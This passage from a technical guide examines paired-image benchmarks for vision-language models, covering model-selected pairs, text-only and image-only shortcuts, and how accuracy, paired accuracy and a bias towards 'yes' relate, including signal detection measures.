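*MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, 2026) applies the format to two more specialised subjects, safety and culture. One set of paired images and captions contrasts a safe scene with an unsafe one, and the other contrasts counterparts from two cultures. The four models tested were generally better at confirming a right match than at rejecting a wrong one, and better at choosing between captions than between images. Cultural pairs are difficult for this format because two cultures' versions of a thing may differ in many details at once.

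Editing an image is the best choice when the rest of the scene has to stay the same, and found photographs are better when the images have to look like the ones people take. A benchmark can include both kinds of pairs, with separate results for each.

### Pairs chosen because CLIP fails on them

MMVP and NaturalBench consist of pairs on which particular models had trouble. This makes the benchmarks harder, but it also affects comparisons between models.

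The effect is clearest for the models used to select the pairs. NaturalBench's mismatch condition is the exact opposite of the condition for passing the group score. On NaturalBench-Retrieval, a version with captions instead of questions, the two selecting models would thus score 0%, while a model that assigned random match scores would pass one group in six. That zero would result from the selection, so it would not show that they are worse than other models. *NaturalBench* therefore leaves the selecting CLIP model out of those results.

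Models that resemble a selecting model may also be at a disadvantage, because they probably make some of the same mistakes. The selecting CLIP model was trained on LAION, an open collection of web images with captions. On NaturalBench-Retrieval, the largest LAION-trained CLIP model has a group score of 21.04%, while an OpenAI CLIP model one-sixth its size scores 23.15%. Yet the larger model beats the smaller one in all seven categories of SugarCrepe, a caption benchmark by Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) whose builders did not select against CLIP. This is only weak evidence, because the 2-point gap on NaturalBench-Retrieval is small enough to be chance and the two benchmarks test different things.

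*Eyes Wide Shut?* has a similar pattern. Its caption version, MMVP-VLM, covers nine kinds of visual detail with 15 pairs each. The CLIP model used to select the original pairs scores 19.3%, the lowest of the ten models tested. MetaCLIP, a model of the same size from another developer, scores 23.7%, only six more pairs out of 135. Many answering models take their image encoder from CLIP, so the selection can affect them too. Across the nine kinds of detail, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP each had a correlation above 0.7 with CLIP's. *Eyes Wide Shut?* takes this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over. It also means a low MMVP score for such a model partly reflects how the builders chose the pairs.

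Selection can change the order of models as well as their scores. To test the value of mining, NaturalBench's builders also had GPT-4 write questions for randomly paired Flickr30K photos. The table gives the group accuracy of four of the seven models they compared:

| Model | Mismatched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 72.5% |
| InternLM-XC2-7B | 29.0% | 84.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 15.9% | 86.0% |
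| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 15.2% | 80.7% |

Of the seven models, GPT-4o ranked first on the mismatched pairs and sixth on the random ones, while LLaVA-NeXT ranked fifth on the mismatched pairs and first on the random ones. *NaturalBench* doesn't report a human check of the random set, so wrong answer labels may account for part of this. Still, a low score on selected pairs doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary photos.

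An automatic filter can also bias a benchmark in a model's favour. VisMin's filter kept an edited image only if LLaVA answered the questions about it correctly, and Awal and colleagues later tested LLaVA, among other models. The filter probably removed some good images because LLaVA answered the questions about them incorrectly.

Benchmark builders who use a model to select pairs should name its exact version, leave it out of the ranking and flag any closely related models. Using several unrelated models to select pairs spreads the disadvantage across them. Including a set of unselected pairs, checked in the same way, lets readers see how much the selection affects the results.

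### Checking for a single difference

The first check is whether the items in a pair differ only in the intended way. A reader can compare the wording of two texts directly. For edited images, VisMin asked annotators whether anything else had changed, and one image in five failed this check.

Software can do part of the checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check in which one model finds the object that the edit should affect and another traces its outline. The check then measures how much the image has changed in colour, edges and local structure. An edit passes if the image has changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it. The measurement allows for the slight, unrequested geometric distortion that editors can introduce across the whole image.

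Ruling out bad edits before making them also helps. The instructions in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* limit each edit to one object or one attribute and exclude changes too small to see clearly. They also require the new answer to be plainly true after the edit and the old one plainly false.

Found photographs will rarely pass such a strict test, but a builder can look for other differences that correlate with the answer across many pairs, like the outdoor and indoor settings in the mug example. Settings that vary randomly add noise but do not reveal the answer.

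### Checking that each caption fits one image and that people agree

A pair has no right answer if a caption fits both images, which happens often. Annotators removed 40% of NaturalBench's mismatched pairs from Flickr30K for this reason. After checking, 1,000 of 3,300 mismatched pairs remained from DOCCI, and 400 of 2,400 remained from the collection behind the Chinese and Hindi versions. Mining for mismatches tends to find such cases because a model that matches a photo to another photo's caption may be right.

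The same fault occurs when only the text changes. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of a photo captioned "a man and a child sitting on a sofa". Replacing "child" with "girl" is supposed to make the caption false, but the child may be a girl. They checked SugarCrepe's altered captions against the images by hand to remove such cases. Winoground's looser rule only required the annotator to prefer one caption, and Diwan and colleagues later found groups in which the difference was unclear.

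Annotators who check the answers need an "unanswerable" option, because without it they have to guess on bad questions and will sometimes guess right. Even with it, a few bad questions get through, and rewriting rejected questions helps only if the new ones are better. Suppose a question is unclear for one of its photos, and each of two annotators independently has an even chance of picking the expected answer. Both will pick it a quarter of the time. If the builder replaces each rejected question with an equally unclear one, up to three times, the chance that one of the four versions gets through is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%.

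The remedy is to test the finished benchmark on new people. NaturalBench's human scores come from three people who had not taken part in the checking. Humans should also be scored the same way as the models. Participants in MMVP's user study answered 95.7% of individual questions correctly, but the models' scores are for pairs. The human score for pairs could be anywhere from 91.4%, if no pair contained two wrong answers, to 95.7%, if every pair with one wrong answer contained two. This range is small compared with the models' scores, but it would matter for a model close to human level.

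### Answering without the image

The next check is to test a model that sees only the text, which should not beat chance. In 2022 and 2023, such models scored far above chance on several popular caption benchmarks.

ARO, from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, and CREPE, a benchmark of the same period, test whether a model can pick the right caption for an image. Their wrong captions come from simple rules that swap, replace or shuffle words, or add "not". Some, such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Ground in a basket on the flowers", can be rejected without seeing the image.

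Hsieh and colleagues measured the problem with two text-only models. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other scores its grammar. The researchers took the caption each model scored highest as its answer, and compared the results with those of 17 CLIP models that were also given the image. The table shows the best text-only result and the best CLIP result for each task. The tasks offer different numbers of captions, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

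| Task | Best text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.80% | 32.74% |
| CREPE, negation | 66.15% | 31.25% |
| ARO, relations | 61.71% | 53.87% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.59% | 63.37% |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 74.33% | 44.89% |

A text-only model came first on nine of the ten tasks examined. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) likewise found that a model could largely solve ARO by choosing the more probable caption.

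SugarCrepe was an attempt to fix this. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions and was told to keep them grammatical and sensible. Hsieh and colleagues removed any that were true of the image, then balanced the rest. For each item, they calculated how much higher Vera scored the right caption than the wrong one, and did the same with the grammar model. They plotted the items by these two gaps, divided the plot into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and kept equal numbers of items from each cell and its mirror image through the origin. On the 7,512 remaining items, each text-only model scored the right caption higher only 49% to 50% of the time, so plausibility and grammar no longer helped identify it.

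The repair made some training methods seem less effective. One of them trains CLIP with wrong captions made by replacing words. It raised accuracy from 77.06% to 94.51% on a similar test built with the old rules, but only from 84.76% to 88.27% on SugarCrepe's replaced-word items. The model had apparently learned to recognise the faults of rule-made captions.

SugarCrepe's captions were balanced against two models but still contained clues that other models could use. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested a captioning model that had been further trained on COCO, the source of the correct captions, giving it SugarCrepe's captions without the images. It averaged 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for a CLIP model that had the images. Even models closely related to SugarCrepe's grammar model reached about 68%.

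Length is part of the explanation. More than a third of SugarCrepe's wrong captions add an object or attribute to the right one, so the wrong caption is usually longer, and longer texts tend to be less probable. The language model LLaMA got over 90% of these items right by choosing the more probable caption. Neither of the filtering models measured length, so the filter did not remove this clue. Instead of relying on a filter, Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same kind of source and matching several images with several captions, as Winoground does.

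Question benchmarks have a form of the same problem, which is why GPT-3.5 scored above chance on six earlier benchmarks after text-only training, but not on NaturalBench. Filtering had not removed every clue there either. MMStar, one of the six, excluded questions that text-only models could answer, but "yes" was still the right answer to its yes-or-no questions three times as often as "no".

The check is worth running even when every question has two images with opposite answers, because it can reveal mistakes, such as a pair that lost one item during cleaning.

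Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give a procedure that needs no separate training data. They divide the benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been the test. The model's gain over its score before training shows how much it learned from patterns in the benchmark itself. On VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. One pattern in VSI-Bench is that over half of its counting questions have the answer "2".

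On MMMU, a benchmark that depends on specialist knowledge, the same training made almost no difference (34.2 before, 33.6 after). But GPT-4o, with no such training, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, apparently from general knowledge. Benchmark builders should therefore test both a strong model without further training and a model trained on the benchmark's text.

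When a paired benchmark is split into training and test sets, all items in a pair or group must go into the same set. If a pair is divided between the sets, the model can learn that a question with the answer "yes" in training will have the answer "no" in the test.

If the check finds a problem, deleting the worst questions helps, but it can remove much of the benchmark. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without images fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with images from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while deleting the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average. In a paired benchmark, the builder would have to delete whole pairs to keep the answers balanced.

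### Answering without the text

If every question appears with both answers, a model can't solve the benchmark from the text alone, but it may still be able to guess answers from the images alone. This could happen in NLVR2, a 2019 benchmark in which each item has two photos side by side and a statement that is true or false of them. Workers saw four pairs of photos, chose two, and wrote a statement that was true of those and false of the others. Every statement therefore started out with two "true" and two "false" items. But the workers chose which pairs would be "true", and they might have favored certain kinds of photos.

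Suhr and Artzi (2019), in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, tested for this with photo pairs that appear more than once in the training data, with different sentences. If the label had nothing to do with the photos, half of the pairs that appear twice would have the same label both times. The actual share was higher, and so were the shares for pairs that appear more often:

| Times a photo pair appears | Number of photo pairs | Same label every time, expected | Same label every time, observed |
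|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33,866 | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 345 | 25.0% | 37.1% |
| 4 | 377 | 12.5% | 27.3% |

To find out how much a model could gain from this, Suhr and Artzi imagined one that ignores the sentence and always answers with the most common label for each photo pair. It would score 83.53% on the 6,982 development items. In 2,300 of these items, the photo pair appears once as "true" and once as "false", so the model gets half of them right. It gets the other 4,682 right, including those whose photo pair appears only once, so its score is (1,150 + 4,682)/6,982.

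This is a ceiling that no real model would reach, because it assumes that the model has memorised the labels. The 2,300 balanced items are a better test of what real models do, since the photos alone can't help there. LXMERT, a model of the time, scored 74.0% on them and 74.9% on the whole development set. VisualBERT scored 66.0% and 67.4%. The models therefore seem to have gained little from the bias in the photos. Suhr and Artzi suggest this is because workers probably tended to choose the two most similar photo pairs of the four, and a model that is given one photo pair at a time can't identify which those were.

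A two-by-two group has this balance because each image has one "yes" and one "no". In other formats, the builder can adapt the five-part test by training a model on images and answers without the questions. If the model beats chance, something in the images predicts the answer.

Generated and edited images need particular care, because a model may be able to tell them from photographs. BiVLC, a benchmark by Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024), extends SugarCrepe by generating an image for each wrong caption, so every group has one real photo and one generated image. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2, a matching model, was over 68 points more accurate at finding the right image when it was generated than when it was a real photo. The model tended to choose the generated image even when given the real photo's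 caption.

A model may prefer the generated images because it detects signs of generation, or because they show clearly what their captions mention, while the same objects in real photos can be small or half hidden. Either way, the preference has nothing to do with the difference between the captions. BiVLC exposes this preference because each image is the right choice for one caption. If the generated image were always wrong, a model could pass just by preferring photographs.

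As a precaution, builders can put both images in a pair through the same editing process. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which an image goes through the editor with no change requested, so any differences from the original come from the editor itself. Builders can use this copy in place of the original, so that both images in the pair carry the editor's traces. They can also check whether models answer differently for the original and the copy. If they do, some failures on the edited pairs may come from the editing process and not from the intended change.

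It also helps to record where each image came from. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) labels every image in its benchmark as drawn by a program, regenerated from an existing image, generated from scratch or edited. Testers can then compare scores across these types to see whether a model's results depend on how the images were made.

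## Why a model that defaults to "yes" loses under paired scoring

The score of a model that answers "yes" to everything depends on how often "yes" is right. On MMStar's yes-or-no questions, where "yes" is right three times as often as "no", it would score 75%. On a balanced set, it would score 50%. If the balanced set consists of minimal pairs, the model's paired accuracy would be 0%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

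The balance of correct answers in a benchmark can change which of two models scores higher. Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, asked eight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether two objects in a photograph had the same colour or material. The objects differed in about three quarters of the 670 questions. Qwen3.5 mostly answered that they were different, so it was right 97.0% of the time when they differed but only 25.6% of the time when they matched. Its overall accuracy of 79.1% was still the highest of the eight models. InternVL3.5 tended to answer that the objects matched, and was right 51.8% of the time when they differed and 76.2% when they matched, or about 58% overall. If matching and differing objects were equally common, InternVL3.5 would score higher than Qwen3.5, at 64.0% against 61.3%.

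### The rule that links accuracy and paired accuracy

A model's hit rate, *H*, is how often it says "yes" when "yes" is right, and its false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often it says "yes" when "no" is right. A perfect model has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%. Both rates are 100% for a model that always says "yes" and 0% for one that always says "no".

On a balanced set, single-item accuracy, *a*, is the average of the accuracy on "yes" items (*H*) and the accuracy on "no" items (1 − *F*):

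*a* = (*H* + 1 − *F*)/2, so 2*a* − 1 = *H* − *F*

When the items form pairs, a model can answer each pair in four ways:

| Reply where "yes" is right | Reply where "no" is right | Kind of pair | Single-item credit | Paired credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Fully right | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | Same-answer | ½ | 0 |
| no | no | Same-answer | ½ | 0 |
| no | yes | Reversed | 0 | 0 |

Let *R* be the share of pairs that are fully right (the paired accuracy), *S* the share of same-answer pairs and *W* the share of reversed pairs. The three shares add up to 1, and the credit column gives *a* = *R* + *S*/2. Replacing *S* with 1 − *R* − *W* and rearranging gives the general rule:

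***R* − *W* = 2*a* − 1 = *H* − *F***

The share of same-answer pairs is twice the gap between accuracy and paired accuracy, *S* = 2(*a* − *R*). A reader who has both scores for the same pairs can therefore calculate all three shares without seeing the model's answers.

The rule holds only if the two questions in every pair have opposite correct answers, both scores cover the same pairs, and the model always gives one of the two permitted answers. If a model refuses one question and gets the other right, the pair adds to *S* in the formula, even though the model did not give the same answer twice.

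The rates also limit how high or low paired accuracy can be. A fully right pair requires a correct "yes" and a correct "no", so *R* cannot exceed the smaller of *H* and 1 − *F*. A model that wrongly says "yes" to 90% of the "no" items can get at most 10% of pairs right, even if its hit rate is 100%. Because *W* cannot be negative, *R* is at least 2*a* − 1.

These limits can be used to estimate a model's paired accuracy from its results on unpaired questions. For example, questions like Wu and Latecki's could be paired so that the objects match in one photograph and differ in the other. If the models' rates stayed the same, and "the same" is treated as the "yes" answer, Qwen3.5's hit rate of 25.6% and false-alarm rate of 3.0% would put its paired accuracy between 22.6% and 25.6%. InternVL3.5's would be between 28.0% and 51.8%. Qwen3.5, which had the highest accuracy on the original questions,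 would therefore do worse than InternVL3.5 on the pairs.

### Two models with the same accuracy

The following two models are invented. Both answer 160 of 200 items correctly, but they differ in how their 40 errors fall across the 100 pairs:

| | Fully right | Same-answer | Reversed | Accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| Model B | 66 | 28 | 6 | 80% | 66% |

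Model B has the higher paired accuracy, and it also has more reversed pairs. Because *R* = (2*a* − 1) + *W*, two models with the same accuracy (*a*) can differ in paired accuracy (*R*) only if they differ in reversals (*W*), and the one with more reversals scores higher.

Model B may not detect any differences that model A misses. Suppose both models can tell the images apart in the same 60 pairs. In the other 40, model A answers "yes" to both images. Model B does the same in 16 of them and flips a coin for each answer in the remaining 24. On average, the coin flips produce 6 fully correct pairs, 12 same-answer pairs and 6 reversed pairs, which gives the totals in the table. Model B's 6-point lead would then be luck. Alternatively, model B may detect a difference in 72 pairs but get it backwards in 6 of them. Both explanations give the same totals, so telling them apart requires looking at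 the reversed pairs.

Guessing raises *R* and *W* equally on average, so *R* − *W* stays the same. Paired accuracy ranks a coin flip above a constant "yes" because it does not subtract the reversals (*W*). Single-item accuracy on a balanced set gives both strategies 50%.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, write that default "yes" answers are "especially penalised by paired accuracy". This is true compared with guessing, but most of the penalty already appears in accuracy on a balanced set. When the share of reversals stays the same, paired accuracy falls two points for every point of accuracy a model loses, whatever caused the loss.

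The same improvement can look different on the two measures. In one of their own experiments, Chan and colleagues adjusted the later layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B by shifting attention weight, which controls how much each part of the input influences the answer, from the text before the image to the image and the question. On NaturalBench's yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 60.22% to 66.02% and paired accuracy from 21.55% to 34.59%. They express these as relative gains of 9.63% and 60.51%, which makes the second look six times as large. In percentage points, the gains are 5.80 and 13.04. Twice the accuracy gain accounts for 11.60 points of the paired gain, and the remaining 1.44 points match a rise in reversed pairs, from 1.1% to 2.6%.

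For this reason, a benchmark's results should include the shares of fully right, same-answer and reversed pairs. If there is room for only one number besides accuracy, the share of reversed pairs is as informative as paired accuracy and harder to misread, because an increase cannot be mistaken for progress.

### NaturalBench's scores, taken apart

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the accuracy and question accuracy that *NaturalBench* reports. Rounding in the reported figures can shift the calculated values by up to 0.2 points.

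| Model | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Same-answer pairs (calculated) | Reversed pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 31.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 34.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 79.9% | 61.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4V | 75.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 58.6% | 1.8% |
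| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-3B) | 56.2% | 14.0% | 84.4% | 1.6% |

For the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, a same-answer pair is one where the model chose the same letter for both images.

When these models fail a pair, they nearly always give the same answer twice. This happens in about 95% of o3's failed pairs and 97% of LLaVA-1.5's, compared with two thirds for random guessing. BLIP-2 gave the same answer to both images in more than four out of five pairs and got both answers wrong in fewer than 2%. Random guessing would get both wrong in about a quarter of pairs, so BLIP-2 was not mostly guessing, even though its accuracy was only 56.2%.

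Independent mistakes can also produce same-answer pairs, so a large share of such pairs does not by itself prove that a model has a default answer. If each of o3's answers had an 86.1% chance of being right, independently of the other answer in the pair, 74.1% of pairs would be fully right, 23.9% would be same-answer and 1.9% would be reversed. The actual shares are close to these, so independent mistakes could explain most of o3's same-answer pairs. For LLaVA-1.5, the same calculation gives 47.5%, 42.9% and 9.7%. But only 1.8% of its pairs are actually reversed, and it has almost 16 points more same-answer pairs than independent mistakes would produce, so its errors depend heavily on which answer is right.

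In the published results, reversals make up between 1.1% and 3.8% of pairs for 53 of the 55 models, so doubling one of these models' accuracy and subtracting 98 gives its question accuracy to within two points. GPT-4o and o3 have the same share of reversals, so the 4.5-point difference in their accuracy becomes a 9.0-point difference in question accuracy. On this benchmark, question accuracy therefore ranks the models in almost the same order as plain accuracy. Its values look strikingly low mainly because it falls about two points for every point of plain accuracy lost.

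The rule can also put newer accuracy figures on the same scale. Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, tested 11 open models on NaturalBench. InternVL3-8B had an accuracy of 79.80%, Qwen3-VL-8B 75.99% and InternVL3.5-8B 71.41%. Their question accuracy must be at least 59.6%, 52.0% and 42.8%, and probably one to four points higher, if they reverse about as many pairs as the earlier models. Newer versions were not always better, since InternVL3.5-8B fell 8.4 points below its predecessor in accuracy, which corresponds to a fall of about 17 points in question accuracy. (Gu and colleagues also report a "joint accuracy", but they calculate it by multiplying probabilities and applying a cut-off, so it isn't the same as question accuracy and the rule doesn't apply to it.)

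### Checking published scores for consistency

If two published scores break the rule, they cannot both describe the same set of balanced pairs. Chan and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.98% on MME in accuracy and 30.77% in paired accuracy. That accuracy would require both answers to be right in at least 58% of pairs. The two scores probably cover different questions. MME's 2,374 questions form 1,187 pairs, but every paired accuracy that Chan and colleagues report for MME is a multiple of 1/130, as it would be if they had scored only 130 pairs.

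The share of questions whose right answer is "yes" is also worth checking. In BEAF and HallusionBench, two other benchmarks in the same study, it is 34.11% and 42.17%. Because neither share is 50%, the questions can't all belong to pairs with one "yes" and one "no", so the shares of same-answer and reversed pairs can't be calculated from the published scores.

NaturalBench's human scores are slightly inconsistent too. An accuracy of 97.5% and a question accuracy of 94.6% imply that −0.4% of pairs were reversed, a negative share that rounding can't explain. The discrepancy is too small to affect any comparison with the models.

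### Why question accuracy is lower than image accuracy

Each item in NaturalBench counts towards both question accuracy, where its partner has the other image, and image accuracy, where its partner has the other question. The right answers are opposite in both cases, so the rule applies to both. Here are the calculated shares for three models:

| Model | Change of image: right / same-answer / reversed | Change of question: right / same-answer / reversed |
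|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73.4% / 25.4% / 1.2% | 75.0% / 22.2% / 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% / 34.4% / 1.2% | 66.4% / 30.4% / 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 39.6% / 58.6% / 1.8% | 44.6% / 48.6% / 6.8% |

*NaturalBench* attributes the lower question accuracy mainly to models that repeat their answer to a question regardless of the image. In the extreme case, a model ignores the images and answers "yes" to the first question in a group and "no" to the second for both images. It gets both questions right for one image and both wrong for the other, so its single-item accuracy and image accuracy are 50%, but its question accuracy is 0%.

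Real models seem to do a milder version of this. LLaVA-1.5 changed its answer in 51.4% of pairs when the question changed, but in only 41.4% when the image changed. Of the ten additional points, five are fully right pairs and five are reversed ones. The split has to be even because question-change and image-change pairs are built from the same answers, so *R* − *W* is the same for both. Image accuracy is higher only because the model changes its answer more often when the question changes, so it doesn't show that the model handles a change of question better than a change of image.

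Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured this dependence on the question more directly for three LLaVA models. Each model first answered NaturalBench's yes-or-no questions without an image. That answer is always right for one of the question's two photographs and wrong for the other. When the models were then given the photographs, their accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower on those that contradicted the text-only answer than on those that matched it.

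Only same-answer pairs can create this gap, because a pair with both answers right or both wrong adds equally to the accuracy on both kinds of photograph. Same-answer pairs therefore made up at least 22% to 37% of the pairs, depending on the model. Vankadaru and DuTell found that the text-only answers were mostly a default "yes" or "no" and did not reflect knowledge about the objects in the questions.

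InstructBLIP with the FlanT5-3B language model is the one exception to the usual order in the published results, with a question accuracy of 35.2% and an image accuracy of 28.1%. These scores imply that it reversed 10.2% of pairs when the image changed, while the other three InstructBLIP models reversed between 2.0% and 3.8%. If the two scores were swapped, the share would be 3.1%, so a swap in the table is more likely than a real difference in behaviour.

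### A default "no" costs just as much

A model that always says "no" also has an accuracy of 50% and a paired accuracy of 0%. More generally, swapping *H* and 1 − *F* changes neither the accuracy nor the limits on paired accuracy. A model with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 35% says "yes" too often, and one with rates of 65% and 5% says "no" too often. Both have an accuracy of 80%, and the paired accuracy of each must be between 60% and 65%. A low paired accuracy can indicate that a model often repeats its answer, but not which answer it repeats.

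Models differ in their default answer, so a tester cannot assume it is "yes". Five of Wu and Latecki's eight models leaned towards "different" and three towards "same". Training can also change a model's preference. In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA and Qwen models to prefer correct responses over versions with one deliberate error, using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for the yes-or-no questions. On NaturalBench, the original models favoured "yes", while the retrained ones shifted towards "no".

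Models that take only text often lean towards "no". *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate preference for "no" in every model it tested on yes-or-no questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes-or-no questions with neutral versions that offered options A and B. In English, the yes-or-no wording increased the number of replies equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The preference was for the word itself, since the models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

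When only the question changes within a pair, a bias towards a word and a bias towards a conclusion can produce different results. Wu and Latecki asked models whether two objects had the same colour, and then whether the same two objects had different colours. On average, the models gave the same reply to both versions of 31.4% of the questions. A model that always answers "no" would do this every time. But a model that always answers as if the objects differ would reply "no" to the first version and "yes" to the second. Both answers would be right if the objects differed and wrong if they matched, but it would never give the same reply to both versions. Changing the image instead of the question exposes both defaults, because each leads to the same reply for both images.

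The hit rate (*H*), false-alarm rate (*F*) and paired accuracy (*R*) together show which answer a model repeats. Hits occur only in pairs the model gets fully right and pairs where it says "yes" twice, so the share of pairs with two "yes" answers is *H* − *R*. Similarly, the share with two "no" answers is (1 − *F*) − *R*. Chan and colleagues' figures for NaturalBench's yes-or-no questions imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B, without the change to its attention, had a hit rate of 95.9% and a false-alarm rate of 75.5%. Its paired accuracy was 21.55%, so it said "yes" to both images in about 74% of pairs and "no" to both in about 3%.

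## Separating a preference for "yes" from a failure to see the difference

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for both images in about three quarters of NaturalBench's yes-or-no pairs. It may have detected no difference between the photographs, or it may have detected one but had such a strong bias towards "yes" that its answer didn't change. The first fault calls for better vision and the second for a different cut-off between "yes" and "no". A tester can start to tell them apart by counting the "yes" answers, then use measures that need hit rates, answer probabilities or extra questions.

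### Counting the "yes" answers

The simplest check compares how often a model says "yes" with how often "yes" is right. POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, includes this comparison. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built it from 500 photographs in COCO, a collection with labels for the objects in each image. Every photograph has six questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about absent ones, so "yes" is right half the time. The test's three versions differ only in the absent objects, which are random, the most common in the collection, or the ones that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest.

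Three of the five models in the study answered "yes" to nearly every question. On the adversarial version, LLaVA did so 99.1% of the time, mPLUG-Owl 98.7% and MultiModal-GPT 100%, and their accuracy was between 50% and 51%. InstructBLIP, the best model, answered "yes" 69.0% of the time and was 74.4% accurate.

POPE's main score, F1, hides this problem. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right. A model that always answers "yes" has a hit rate of 100% and is right 50% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 66.7%, while one that always answers "no" gets zero. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything would therefore score about 66.7% however the question was worded. But Li and colleagues took LLaVA's steady F1, between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings, as evidence that POPE is stable.

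The comparison also depends on correct labels. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck all the answers. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% should have been "no" and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "no" that were wrong or ambiguous. A typical mistake was a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Once the wrong labels are corrected and the ambiguous questions removed, "yes" is right for only about 43% of the remaining questions. This changes which models seem to lean towards "yes". The table gives each model's share of "yes" answers minus the true share, averaged over the three versions:

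| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | +4.0 points | +7.5 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | −0.3 | +3.8 |
| Ovis2-4B | −4.0 | +1.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | −6.3 | −0.6 |

InternVL2.5-78B's apparent lean towards "no" came mostly from correctly rejecting objects that weren't there. InternVL2.5-26B also fell from first to tenth of 17 models on F1.

An earlier correction, POPE-R, from *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024), also fixed labels and dropped ambiguous cases. Label errors matter more as models improve. In *SpecLook* (2026), a system using a single view of the image gave 234 answers that were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were ambiguous and 56 were wrong. Anyone who uses POPE should use the corrected labels and calculate from them the share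 of questions whose correct answer is "yes".

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds two measures of bias. The benchmark has 1,129 yes-or-no items and 346 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions. Experts edited 181 of the images to change the right answer to a question. Some questions also appear without an image, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. A model gets paired credit for a question only if it answers correctly every time the question appears, which can be three times. GPT-4V did this for 31.42% of the questions, and the other models in the study stayed below 16%.

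The yes percentage difference is the model's share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". The false positive ratio is the share of the model's wrong answers that are "yes". On NaturalBench's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hit rate of 95.9% and false-alarm rate of 75.5% give a yes percentage difference of +35.7 points and a false positive ratio of 95%.

A false positive ratio of 0.5, which Guan and colleagues treat as ideal, is ideal only when "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. In the version of HallusionBench that Chan and colleagues tested, "yes" was correct 42.17% of the time. Answering by coin flip would give an expected ratio of 0.58, because there are more chances to say "yes" wrongly. The ratio is also unstable for accurate models, since it may be calculated from only a few mistakes.

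Neither measure shows how well a model tells the images apart. A perfect model and one that answers by coin flip both have a yes percentage difference of zero on a balanced set.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, gives one number for how well a model tells "yes" items from "no" items and another for how strongly it favours one answer. It assumes that each question gives the model some evidence for "yes", and that the model answers "yes" when this evidence exceeds a cut-off. It also assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve (a normal distribution) across items where "yes" is right and another, usually centred lower, across items where "no" is right.

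Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the centres. A negative *c* means that the cut-off is below the halfway point, so the model leans towards "yes". Both come from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

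*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

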